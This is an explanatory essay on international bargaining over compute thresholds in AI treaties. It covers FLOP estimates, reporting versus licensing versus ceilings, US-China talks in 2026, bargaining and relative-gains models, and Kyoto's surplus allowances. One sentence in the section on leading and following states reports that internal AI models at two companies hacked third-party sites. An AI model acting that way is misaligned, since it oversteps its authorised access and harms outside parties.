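# Bargaining between leading and lagging AI states over where a treaty threshold falls

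## What are states bargaining over when they set an AI treaty threshold?

An international treaty on advanced AI would need a rule for which systems it covers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had put forward since 2023 and found that most would cover a model only if training it took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. This number is the treaty's threshold. Where it falls decides which countries' developers must change their plans, so states have reason to bargain over it.

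### Counting the compute in a training run

Developers train a model by making a very long series of small corrections to its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. The corrections consist of additions and multiplications, each called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

Anyone who knows four things can estimate that total: how many chips ran, how many operations each can do per second, what share of that peak the chips achieved, and for how long they ran. Take 20,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 type, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) at a precision common in training. Suppose they reach 40% of their peak, since chips spend a good deal of time waiting for data, and run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

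20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The same cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, after about two weeks. It would need nearly five months to reach 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order (since revoked).

A developer can also calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For an ordinary dense model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens again comes to 6 × 10^25 operations. An inspector can then compare the total implied by the declared model with the total implied by the observed data centre, and a fivefold difference would need explaining.

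The estimate is uncertain because an outsider would have to guess the utilisation, and assuming 30% instead of 40% lowers the total by a quarter. Chips also work faster at lower numerical precision (an H100 roughly doubles its rate in 8-bit arithmetic), so a treaty would have to specify how to count operations. Errors of this size matter a lot when a developer has sized a run to stop just short of the threshold, but hardly at all when a run is ten times over it.

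A bigger dispute is over which computing counts toward the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether to count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, or also later training and the computing used when people run the model. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on later training. The model stays under a 10^26 threshold if only pre-training counts, but crosses it if later training counts too. Agreeing on 10^26 therefore settles little unless negotiators also agree on what to count.

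Drafters accept these drawbacks mainly because a developer knows its compute in advance. A developer that has booked 20,000 chips for 90 days can work out the total before the first day, so a government can ask for notice or refuse permission before there is a model to steal or misuse. A 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Outsiders can detect it because large clusters fill large buildings and draw a lot of power. It is excludable because a small number of firms make the chips and could withhold them, and quantifiable because the operations add up to a figure that two governments can compare.

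A threshold based on what a model can do would track the risks people worry about more directly. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the tests are weak. Rewording a prompt can shift a score substantially, and the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that a model is probably safe in one respect if it fails a test for that dangerous skill, but may still be harmless if it passes, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. A threshold could instead use parameter counts, but these track compute and are harder to monitor, or the quality of training data, for which nobody has a standard measure.

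Compute tracks capability only roughly. The connection rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have observed in past models, and critics such as Hooker object to basing regulation on them. Better methods also make a fixed threshold looser over time. If a year of improvements halves the compute that a given ability requires, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will by then allow models that would have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP when states agreed to it. Several drafts therefore include a revision clause. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number, and Heim and Koessler think revisions might be needed every couple of months. A state that signs such a treaty accepts a revision procedure as well as a number, so it will also care who can vote on revisions.

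### Report, license or forbid

A threshold only identifies the training runs that deserve attention. The duty that the treaty attaches to it determines whether the same number has mild or drastic consequences.

If a treaty sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the effect on the 6 × 10^25 FLOP run from the example depends on what the treaty requires above that line. Under a duty to report, the developer tells its government or an international body about the run and then goes ahead. The state gives up little besides some secrecy. Biden's order worked this way inside the United States. Under a duty to obtain a licence, the developer has to wait for approval, and states also argue over who grants it and what they may demand. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, auditors would examine the model, the security around it and the company's governance, and an international network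 of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks looked unacceptable. Under a ban, the threshold is a ceiling and the run does not happen. A state might well accept a reporting rule at 10^25 FLOP but reject a ceiling at 10^26 FLOP.

Some draft treaties set more than one threshold, with different rules at each. Tolga Bilge's draft would let only a joint international laboratory conduct training runs above a lower threshold, and would ban all runs above a higher one, including the laboratory's. For national developers, the lower threshold would therefore already act as a ban.

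A rough measure does more harm when the treaty imposes a heavier duty. If a reporting rule catches a harmless model, the developer loses a few days to paperwork. A ceiling would stop that model from being built, while still allowing a dangerous one trained cheaply enough to stay under the limit. Heavier duties are also harder to verify. A reporting scheme can run largely on developers' declarations, with occasional checks. A ceiling gives a state a motive to hide a training run, so its rivals will want inspectors or some way of monitoring chips before they rely on it.

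Treaty drafts mostly regulate the training of models, but the closest the United States has come to licensing applies to their release. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes a secret, de facto licensing system that the Trump administration built over a few months. The administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses a compute figure. It exempts Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

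### Leading, following and distant states

How much a threshold matters to a state depends on how close its developers are to crossing it. The United States is the leading state, since its companies train the most capable models. Following states have developers who train large models but trail the frontier by months or a few years. China is the most advanced of them, and France, where the company Mistral is based, is another. Distant states have no prospect of training a frontier model soon, and they make up most of the membership of the United Nations.

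Governments disagree on these labels. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Washington's lead negotiator on AI with China, refers to "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, refers instead to "two leading AI powers" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

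In early December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, put the best Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which companies only sell access to. This figure measures the lag in capability among released models.

Public scores don't measure any lead in models that companies keep to themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models of theirs had hacked third-party sites, according to the Center for American Progress. Chinese companies may be holding models back as well. The gap looks different in hardware. In November Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own line of AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That was a negotiator's guess, and he made it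 while defending chip restrictions.

Neither of these gaps is measured in FLOP, the unit a treaty would use for its threshold. Months on a benchmark do not convert into a ratio of training compute, because a company can catch up through a bigger run, better methods, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Washington accuses Chinese companies of distillation. A lagging state could be three months behind in capability and much further behind in compute. A single threshold might then cover the leader's next model but not the lagging state's nearly equal one.

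### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, President Trump visited Beijing, where he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. By July, there were reports of a first round in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described that round as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

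More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies pushed for something stronger. They signed a letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, without specifying how. On 8 September, Bessent said of a pause, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Even the Center for American Progress, which wants the two governments to discuss slowing down, told readers not to expect a treaty from the September talks.

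At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks left out chip export controls, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later, with Xi in Washington for a state visit, Trump wrote in a post that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026).

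The visit produced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese bulletin on the same agreement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "artificial intelligence". The difference is small, but a treaty threshold needs much more precise definitions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

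Days later, on 29 September, Trump also signed a domestic arrangement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary, and none apply to foreign states.

In November the talks came closer to the subject of a threshold. Before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments that test models have to decide which ones to test, and a compute figure is one obvious way to do it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent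 said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a military commitment. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

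Other states have had no part in these talks, and the two powers differ on where they might take part. Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Xi has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization and expressed some openness to international cooperation on governance.

No government appears to have proposed a numerical compute threshold for a treaty. The public accounts of the May, September and November meetings contain no figure in FLOP, and neither side has said publicly which of the three duties it could accept. The existing numbers come from national and European rules and from unofficial drafts, whose first thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Most of the bargaining over a threshold is therefore still to come, and any account of how it would go has to rely on what states stand to gain or lose, what they have said about related questions, and how they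 behaved when they set ceilings on other things.

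## How would different states value a high or a low threshold?

A government weighing a proposed threshold has to compare the world under that number with the world under no treaty. Other states hold back, so their systems are less likely to cause a disaster. Its own developers may have to hold back too, and the country loses whatever their models would have done for it. It has to declare its training runs or admit inspectors, which costs money and secrets. It also ends up closer to its rivals, or further from them. In short:

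value of a threshold = risk reduction from others' restraint − own forgone capability − monitoring and disclosure costs ± change in relative position

States lose a lot by giving up AI capability because the technology has so many civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe how states would like to curb costly military competition over a dual-use technology without curbing its valuable civilian uses. A compute ceiling cannot limit military uses alone, since one training run can produce a model that serves both hospitals and an army.

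### Four states and four ceilings

Suppose four states have planned their largest training runs for next year. In this invented example, the leader plans 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the follower 3 × 10^25, a smaller builder 3 × 10^24 and a state far behind them 10^22. The table shows the effect of each ceiling, assuming that every state it binds (forces to do less than planned) trains right up to the limit.

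| Ceiling (FLOP) | States it binds | Leader's cut | Follower's cut | Leader to follower | Follower to smaller builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | none | none | none | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 10^26 | leader | 3-fold | none | 3.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 10^25 | leader, follower | 30-fold | 3-fold | 1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10^24 | leader, follower, smaller builder | 300-fold | 30-fold | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

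The follower benefits from a threshold of 10^26, because the leader's run shrinks by two thirds while the follower's plans stay the same. At 10^25, the follower has the same compute as the leader, but it has to cut its own run by two thirds, and the smaller builder gets much closer. A threshold of 10^24 shrinks the follower's run by another factor of ten without improving its position relative to the leader. The distant state can train what it planned under any of these thresholds. Even with equal compute, a leader with better methods would stay ahead.

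We can compare the ceilings on a common scale of points, using weights that are invented, like the plans. Capability tends to rise with each multiplication of compute, so a state loses one point for a tenfold cut in its own run and half a point for a threefold cut. A tenfold change in the ratio between leader and follower also counts for one point, and monitoring counts for a quarter of a point. A government with little fear of an AI disaster might value a tenfold cut in someone else's run at half a point, while a badly worried one might value it at two points.

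| Ceiling | Leader, little worry | Follower, little worry | Leader, much worry | Follower, much worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10^26 | −1.25 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10^25 | −2.5 | 1 | −1.75 | 3.25 |
| 10^24 | −2.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

A state's reservation point is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no treaty, which is a score of zero on this scale. The zone of agreement consists of the thresholds at which every state whose signature matters scores above zero. If both governments worry little, the zone is empty, because the follower would sign at three of the four ceilings and the leader at none. The leader would then sign only if someone made up for its loss in another way.

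If both sides worry a lot, the bargaining zone contains only the lowest ceiling, 10^24. A ceiling of 10^26 restrains no other state, so the leader would give up capability and position, gain no safety from others, and end up worse off whatever weights one chooses. At 10^24 the leader gives up far more, but two other states also stop. A compromise figure between no treaty and 10^24 would therefore suit a very worried leader worse than either extreme. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues more generally that pacing AI makes sense for one side only when it can be fairly sure that the other is held back too.

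The table scores a 10^26 threshold against the states' current plans. The follower's plans will grow, and in a year or two the threshold may constrain the follower as well. A leader that looks that far ahead would value a 10^26 threshold somewhat more than the table shows.

### Licensing can reverse the preferences

If the same numbers mark the point above which a run needs a licence, nobody has to shrink a run, but builders above that point face delay and disclosure. In this example, each builder is six months ahead of the next, and a licence takes two months.

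| Licensing threshold (FLOP) | Who must wait | Leader's lead over follower | Follower's lead over smaller builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | nobody | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10^26 | leader | 4 months | 6 months |
| 10^25 | leader, follower | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10^24 | leader, follower, smaller builder | 6 months | 6 months |

When the threshold was a ceiling and the leader had little worry, it preferred 10^26 to 10^25, but it prefers 10^25 when the threshold triggers licensing. Its largest run needs approval at either number, so the lower one adds little to its burden and makes the follower wait and open its laboratories too. For the follower, 10^25 was the best option as a ceiling but is the worst as a licensing threshold, because the follower has to obtain a licence, gains nothing on the leader and loses two months relative to the smaller builder.

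The leading state would not want the threshold to be too low, because a threshold of 10^24 would also catch many of its own smaller runs, and each would need an application. A negotiator can infer very little about what a state wants from the fact that it "favours a low threshold" alone.

### Holding out for the better number

Suppose both governments value the safety checks enough to prefer a licence at either 10^25 or 10^26 to no treaty. They then both want a deal but disagree about which one. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly every attempt at international cooperation begins this way. In his account, states usually first face a coordination problem, in which they bargain over which of several options to settle on, and then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they must enforce the terms because each is tempted to cheat. Earlier theorists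 had tended to classify each case as one or the other.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Each would take either deal over none, but they rank them differently, so each waits for the other to give in. Meanwhile, both go without the benefits of an agreement. In his worked example, the better deal is worth one unit a year more than the worse one, each state loses five units a year while there is no deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is one year. With a discount rate of 2%, the same formula gives an average delay of five years.

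Fearon showed that the more a state cares about the future, the more reason it has to hold out for better terms in an agreement that will last for decades. Caring about the future also discourages cheating, which is why earlier theorists had mostly treated it as good for cooperation. Fearon's argument implies that states would fight hardest over a compute threshold that everyone expects to be permanent, and less hard over one due for review every year.

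The model allows only two deals, while a threshold can be set anywhere. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer on whether a wider choice of offers shortens the wait for a deal. In the licensing example, the follower would care a great deal whether the threshold fell just above or just below its planned 3 × 10^25, but hardly at all whether it was 5 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^25. Compromise is harder when a small change in the threshold can matter that much to one side.

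In Fearon's model, the state that loses less without a deal can hold out longer. Krasner had also stressed power in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which dealt with broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. He found that states in these fields were arguing over points on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no state can do better without another doing worse, rather than failing to spot deals that would help everyone. Interests and relative power explained which arrangement emerged. On this view, better science and better inspectors would not settle whether the threshold falls at 10^25 or 10^26. The leading state keeps its lead if there is no treaty, which seems to strengthen its position, but if its government is more frightened than its rival's, it has more to lose from delay, and the rival can exploit that.

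Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is holding out for better terms or has nothing to gain from a deal. American officials in the 1950s showed little interest in arms agreements with the Soviet Union, and one historian concluded that they preferred an arms race to any conceivable agreement. Fearon reads the record differently, quoting a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that Washington should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the race was costly but expected the Soviets to tire of it first. Bessent's remark that the United States cannot pause because China won't fits either reading.

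Deadlines can end such a wait. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments did not make their key concessions until just before Congress's grant of negotiating authority expired. Negotiations over a compute threshold have no comparable deadline.

### When the other side gains more

Under the 10^24 ceiling two worried governments both come out ahead, but the follower gains far more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that this alone can sink a deal. With no world government to protect them, states fear that a partner who gains more today will be a stronger enemy later. He called them "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care less about getting ahead than about not letting others get ahead of them. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out the formula that Grieco proposed:

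utility = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

Here k is the state's sensitivity to gaps. The example no longer needs a separate score for position, because k now accounts for it. At a threshold of 10^24, the worried leader gains 1.25 points and the follower 4.25. The leader's utility is then 1.25 − 3k, and it refuses if k is above about 0.42. Grieco took k to be above zero even between allies. It would presumably be higher between Washington and Beijing than between Washington and Paris.

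Lieshout objected that Grieco had left out the status quo. A state may hate that an ally gains more from an alliance, but still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. An uncontrolled AI system could be that enemy. A leading state convinced of the danger would accept an unequal bargain, but one that thinks the present race is safe enough has no such reason to accept.

Two further works suggest that a state's k is not fixed. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face rather than their preferences. If he is right, the leader should care more about its compute ratio when an AI lead makes a crippling cyberattack possible, and less when good defences would make one futile. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative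 gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less among several. This may be because a state can gain on one rival while losing ground to another, as the follower does with the leader and the smaller builder at 10^25 in the worked example. By this argument, a threshold should be easier to agree among many AI states than between two. But Snidal allowed that relative gains could still shape cooperation where a few states dominate, as they do in frontier AI.

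Fearon argues that states can bargain hard over shares without fearing relative gains. That fear blocks a deal only if a state expects its rival to use the gains against it and the two cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the present balance. Part of the difficulty comes from using a single ceiling, which makes the balance hard to preserve because every state above it comes down to the same level. Separate ceilings of 10^26 for the leader and 10^25 for the follower would cut both by a factor of three and keep the ratio at 10 to 1.

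### What inspectors would learn

The scores deducted a flat quarter of a point for monitoring, which is probably their least realistic feature. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. But inspectors also see things that would help in a war, and if they see too much, their government may do better by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible when the watching state needs more openness than the watched state can safely allow, even if both would gain from one.

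Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

An inspector who checks an AI training run might also learn how the developer trains its models, and the leading state has more of these secrets to lose. But Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse in closed states, where the press reveals little and the military owns the sites, a description that fits China better than the United States.

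The level of the ceiling also affects how intrusive inspections would have to be. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be more intrusive when the forbidden activity is small, quick, possible at many sites and easy to mistake for civilian work. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100 chips about a month, while a run of 10^26 takes a cluster twenty times as large nearly five months. Inspectors enforcing a 10^24 ceiling would therefore have to inspect many ordinary data centres. If that raised the deduction for monitoring from a quarter of a point to more than half a point, the worried leader's score at 10^24 would turn negative, and the only agreement in the table would disappear.

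Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A tamper-proof meter that reported only the FLOP used in a run would come close to meeting that condition. It might do more to help states agree on a low threshold than any improvement in trust.

### Hidden plans, company interests and catastrophe

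The tables assume that everyone knows the four plans, but real plans are commercial or state secrets. Suppose the follower bluffs and claims to be planning 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the leader. A 10^26 ceiling would then seem to cut both plans by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. A badly worried leader would score it at 0.25 instead of −1.25 and might sign, although the ceiling would not reduce the follower's real plan. The leader could check the claim against the follower's chips and power supply, but only roughly. Fearon notes that states are usually unsure how little the other side would settle for, which gives them a reason to bluff. In the version of his model with private information, a state proves that it can live without a deal by holding out, so some delay would serve a purpose even though it hurts both sides.

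Companies train most frontier models, and their interests can differ from their government's in either direction. A 10^25 ceiling would put the leading state's biggest developer level with its domestic competitors, so that firm has a strong reason to oppose it, while the people who would gain a little safety have less reason to organise. But a leading company might also welcome a rule that slows its challengers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for "pacing the frontier". Wagman left a closed meeting with developers convinced that their concern was genuine, but thought it fair to ask whether such calls also serve competitive interests. A government that relies on the affected firms to estimate how much capability it would forgo may therefore misjudge whether a threshold helps or harms it. Domestic politics also slows bargaining, since leaders who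 must win over agencies and interest groups find each new offer difficult to make.

The model is most sensitive to beliefs about catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out a game in which a leader and a follower consider a mutual pause, which acts like a ceiling at today's capability. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The payoffs are:

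both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

A pause that holds is therefore worth 1.5 to each country, and 0.9 of that comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 0.86, so both would sign. They would not sign if monitoring cost twice as much.

If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 20% instead of 40% and nothing else changes, Gan's formulas give a gain of 0.9 from pausing and a monitoring cost of about 1.3, so the zone of agreement is empty. The pause becomes worth its monitoring cost at a race risk of about 27%. Above about 53%, the case for a treaty collapses because the threat to resume racing no longer deters cheating. A government that believes a two-sided race would probably be fatal does better to let the cheater win, and the cheater knows this.

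Gan points out that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so the 27% and the 53% should not be taken literally. The upper limit also applies only if racing is the only punishment available. A government that could respond to a breach with sanctions or by cutting off chip supplies would not have to choose between surrender and a race it expects to be fatal.

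## Why would a state want a limit just above its own plans?

The follower in the worked example plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its government can propose a ceiling slightly above that figure, which would let its developers carry on as planned but force the leader to cut its run almost tenfold. The government would get credit abroad for accepting limits on AI, and it could assure its own companies that nothing will change, so they would have no reason to fight the treaty. The only burden on the follower would be admitting inspectors.

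On the points scale used earlier, a follower that worries little about catastrophe would score about 1.25 with a ceiling just above its own plans, more than with any of the four round-number ceilings. A very worried follower would score about 2.75, but it would score 5.25 with a ceiling of 10^24. A limit just above one's own plans therefore appeals most to a government that wants to gain on its rivals or look responsible and doesn't think the technology is very dangerous.

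By the same reasoning, the smaller builder would ask for a limit a little over 3 × 10^24 and the leader for one a little over 3 × 10^26. If the treaty needs all their signatures and each state refuses any limit below its own plan, they can agree only on a limit at or above the largest plan. The limit then rises to the leader's figure, and every planned run goes ahead as it would have without the treaty.

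The leader has as much reason to exaggerate its plans as the follower had in the earlier example. If it plans to use 3 × 10^26 but declares 9 × 10^26, it gets a ceiling with room to grow. If the others demand a sacrifice, it can offer to cut its declared plan by two thirds and still do everything it intended. A state that had declared its plans honestly would have to give up some of them to make the same cut.

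### Judging a treaty by what it changes

A treaty of this kind would have an excellent compliance record. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warned against taking comfort from such records. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even though violations are rarely punished, and had concluded that treaties need good management more than enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign. Without enforcement, states can still comply at a high rate by choosing treaties that require little change, so the compliance rate doesn't show whether enforcement matters.

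They proposed comparing treaties by depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggested using a rough substitute, either the situation when states signed or the trend in the years before.

Their model explains why shallow treaties are easy to keep. Two states each charge tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them together. Each would gain from the other's cut but would gain more by cheating, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of ending cooperation for good cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. Perfect compliance with the 5% treaty would therefore be very weak evidence that states would keep a 30% one.

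The history of oil tankers fits this account. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged several times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied, although the tanks were expensive. Downs and colleagues also point to trade, where the rules became stricter as the penalties for breaking them became more automatic.

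Arms control offers mixed evidence that states choose limits close to their own plans. The strategic arms limits of the 1970s largely matched what both sides already planned to build, while the deep cuts around the end of the Cold War had no provisions for enforcement. Those later cuts may not have been as deep as they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing. Judging how deep they were requires a guess about what would have happened without the treaties.

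### Treaties that write down existing intentions

Economists have asked the same question about environmental treaties. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, modelled countries that each pay for their own pollution cuts while all of them benefit from the total:

net benefit to a country = w × total cuts − c × (own cuts)² / 2

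Here w is what each country gains from a unit of cuts anywhere, and c sets how quickly the cost of cutting rises. A country acting alone cuts w/c. If all N countries cooperated, each would cut N times as much. With ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, each cuts 40 units alone and 400 under full cooperation, which raises the ten countries' combined net benefit from 38,000 to 200,000. But a treaty of all ten would not last, because each member would do better by leaving. The largest stable treaty has three members, and the ten countries' combined net benefit under it is 57,200. In another version of the model, where each further cut brings less benefit, many countries may sign, but only when cooperation adds little to what they would do alone.

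Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, might be such a case. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the report's last chapter, cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it $1,373 billion, so the United States had good reason to make them whatever other countries did. Other countries' participation did add about $2,200 billion to the US benefit. The estimate also covers only one signatory, so it cannot show that every other country would have acted alone.

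Free riding can also occur in a treaty that everyone joins and obeys. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), argues that the members of a consensus treaty may all promise too little, because they could not credibly punish anyone for breaking a bigger promise. He thinks a broad, shallow treaty can still be better than a narrow, deep one when costs fall as more countries take part. A narrow treaty looks more promising for compute than for the climate, since only a few states train AI models near the frontier and, in Barrett's analysis, two or three states can hold each other to real cuts.

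### Surplus allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave Russia and Ukraine limits above what they were on course to emit. It held industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to a percentage of an earlier level, usually that of 1990. Russia and Ukraine were allowed 100% of their 1990 level, but their economies had shrunk after the Soviet collapse, and their emissions were already well below that level when governments negotiated the targets (Carbon Market Watch, 2013). Each state received one allowance per tonne of its limit and could sell any it did not need.

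The table takes Russia's final accounts from the UNFCCC's *Report on the individual review of the report upon expiration* (2016) and Ukraine's from the UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for Ukraine for the first commitment period* (2017). Amounts are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

| | Limit, 2008–2012 | Actual emissions | Surplus | Surplus as share of limit |
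|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 16.62 | 11.19 | 5.43 | 33% |
| Ukraine | 4.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 57% |

UN reviewers found Russia fully compliant. Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* (2015) reports that Ukraine was the only one of 36 countries that failed to hand in enough allowances by the deadline. This made it the only country on record as breaking the rules, although it had emitted less than half of what its limit allowed. It held about twice as many allowances as it needed and made up the shortfall later.

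Many people saw the surplus coming. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, forecast that it would be worth between $22 billion and $170 billion in their central scenario. They expected Russia and Ukraine to leave the treaty once the surplus ran out and the limit began to cost them something. The surplus turned out larger than they forecast but earned less. By March 2012 Ukraine had sold more than 100 million allowances, the most of any developed country according to The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (2012), but only about 4% of its eventual surplus. Later that year governments capped purchases of leftover allowances for the next period, and the EU, Japan and several others pledged to buy none. Russia finished with 5.14 billion unused allowances and did not ask to carry any forward.

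Negotiators may have knowingly granted surplus emission allowances to secure participation. Barrett (2008) says in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Russia and the other former communist economies took part because they received a surplus. He adds that when a country meets its target by buying these surplus allowances, global emissions may not fall at all compared with business as usual.

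A ceiling on the size of a single training run creates no unused allowance that a country could sell. A treaty that gave each country a yearly compute budget could repeat the Kyoto problem, especially if it based the budgets on declared plans and let countries trade them. The follower could declare ten times the compute it meant to use and sell the surplus to the leader, and both would comply without either training less.

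### When an empty limit can start to bind

Defenders of a generous ceiling reply that plans grow, so a limit that binds no state at signing may bind several a few years later. A government can give up an unbuilt data centre more easily than it can close one with workers and investors. Companies that expect the ceiling to last can plan around it, and inspectors can practise counting compute before anyone has much reason to cheat.

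Some treaties have become stricter in this way. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out 20 substances almost entirely by the end of the century, with a fund to help poorer members and a ban on trading those substances with non-members. Treaties that look shallow may also do more than critics assume. Isaksen (2018) notes that recent studies had found no effect of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions. According to a summary by the LSE, Isaksen used new data to estimate what emissions would have been without Helsinki and two later air-pollution protocols, and found that the protocols had caused sizeable reductions.

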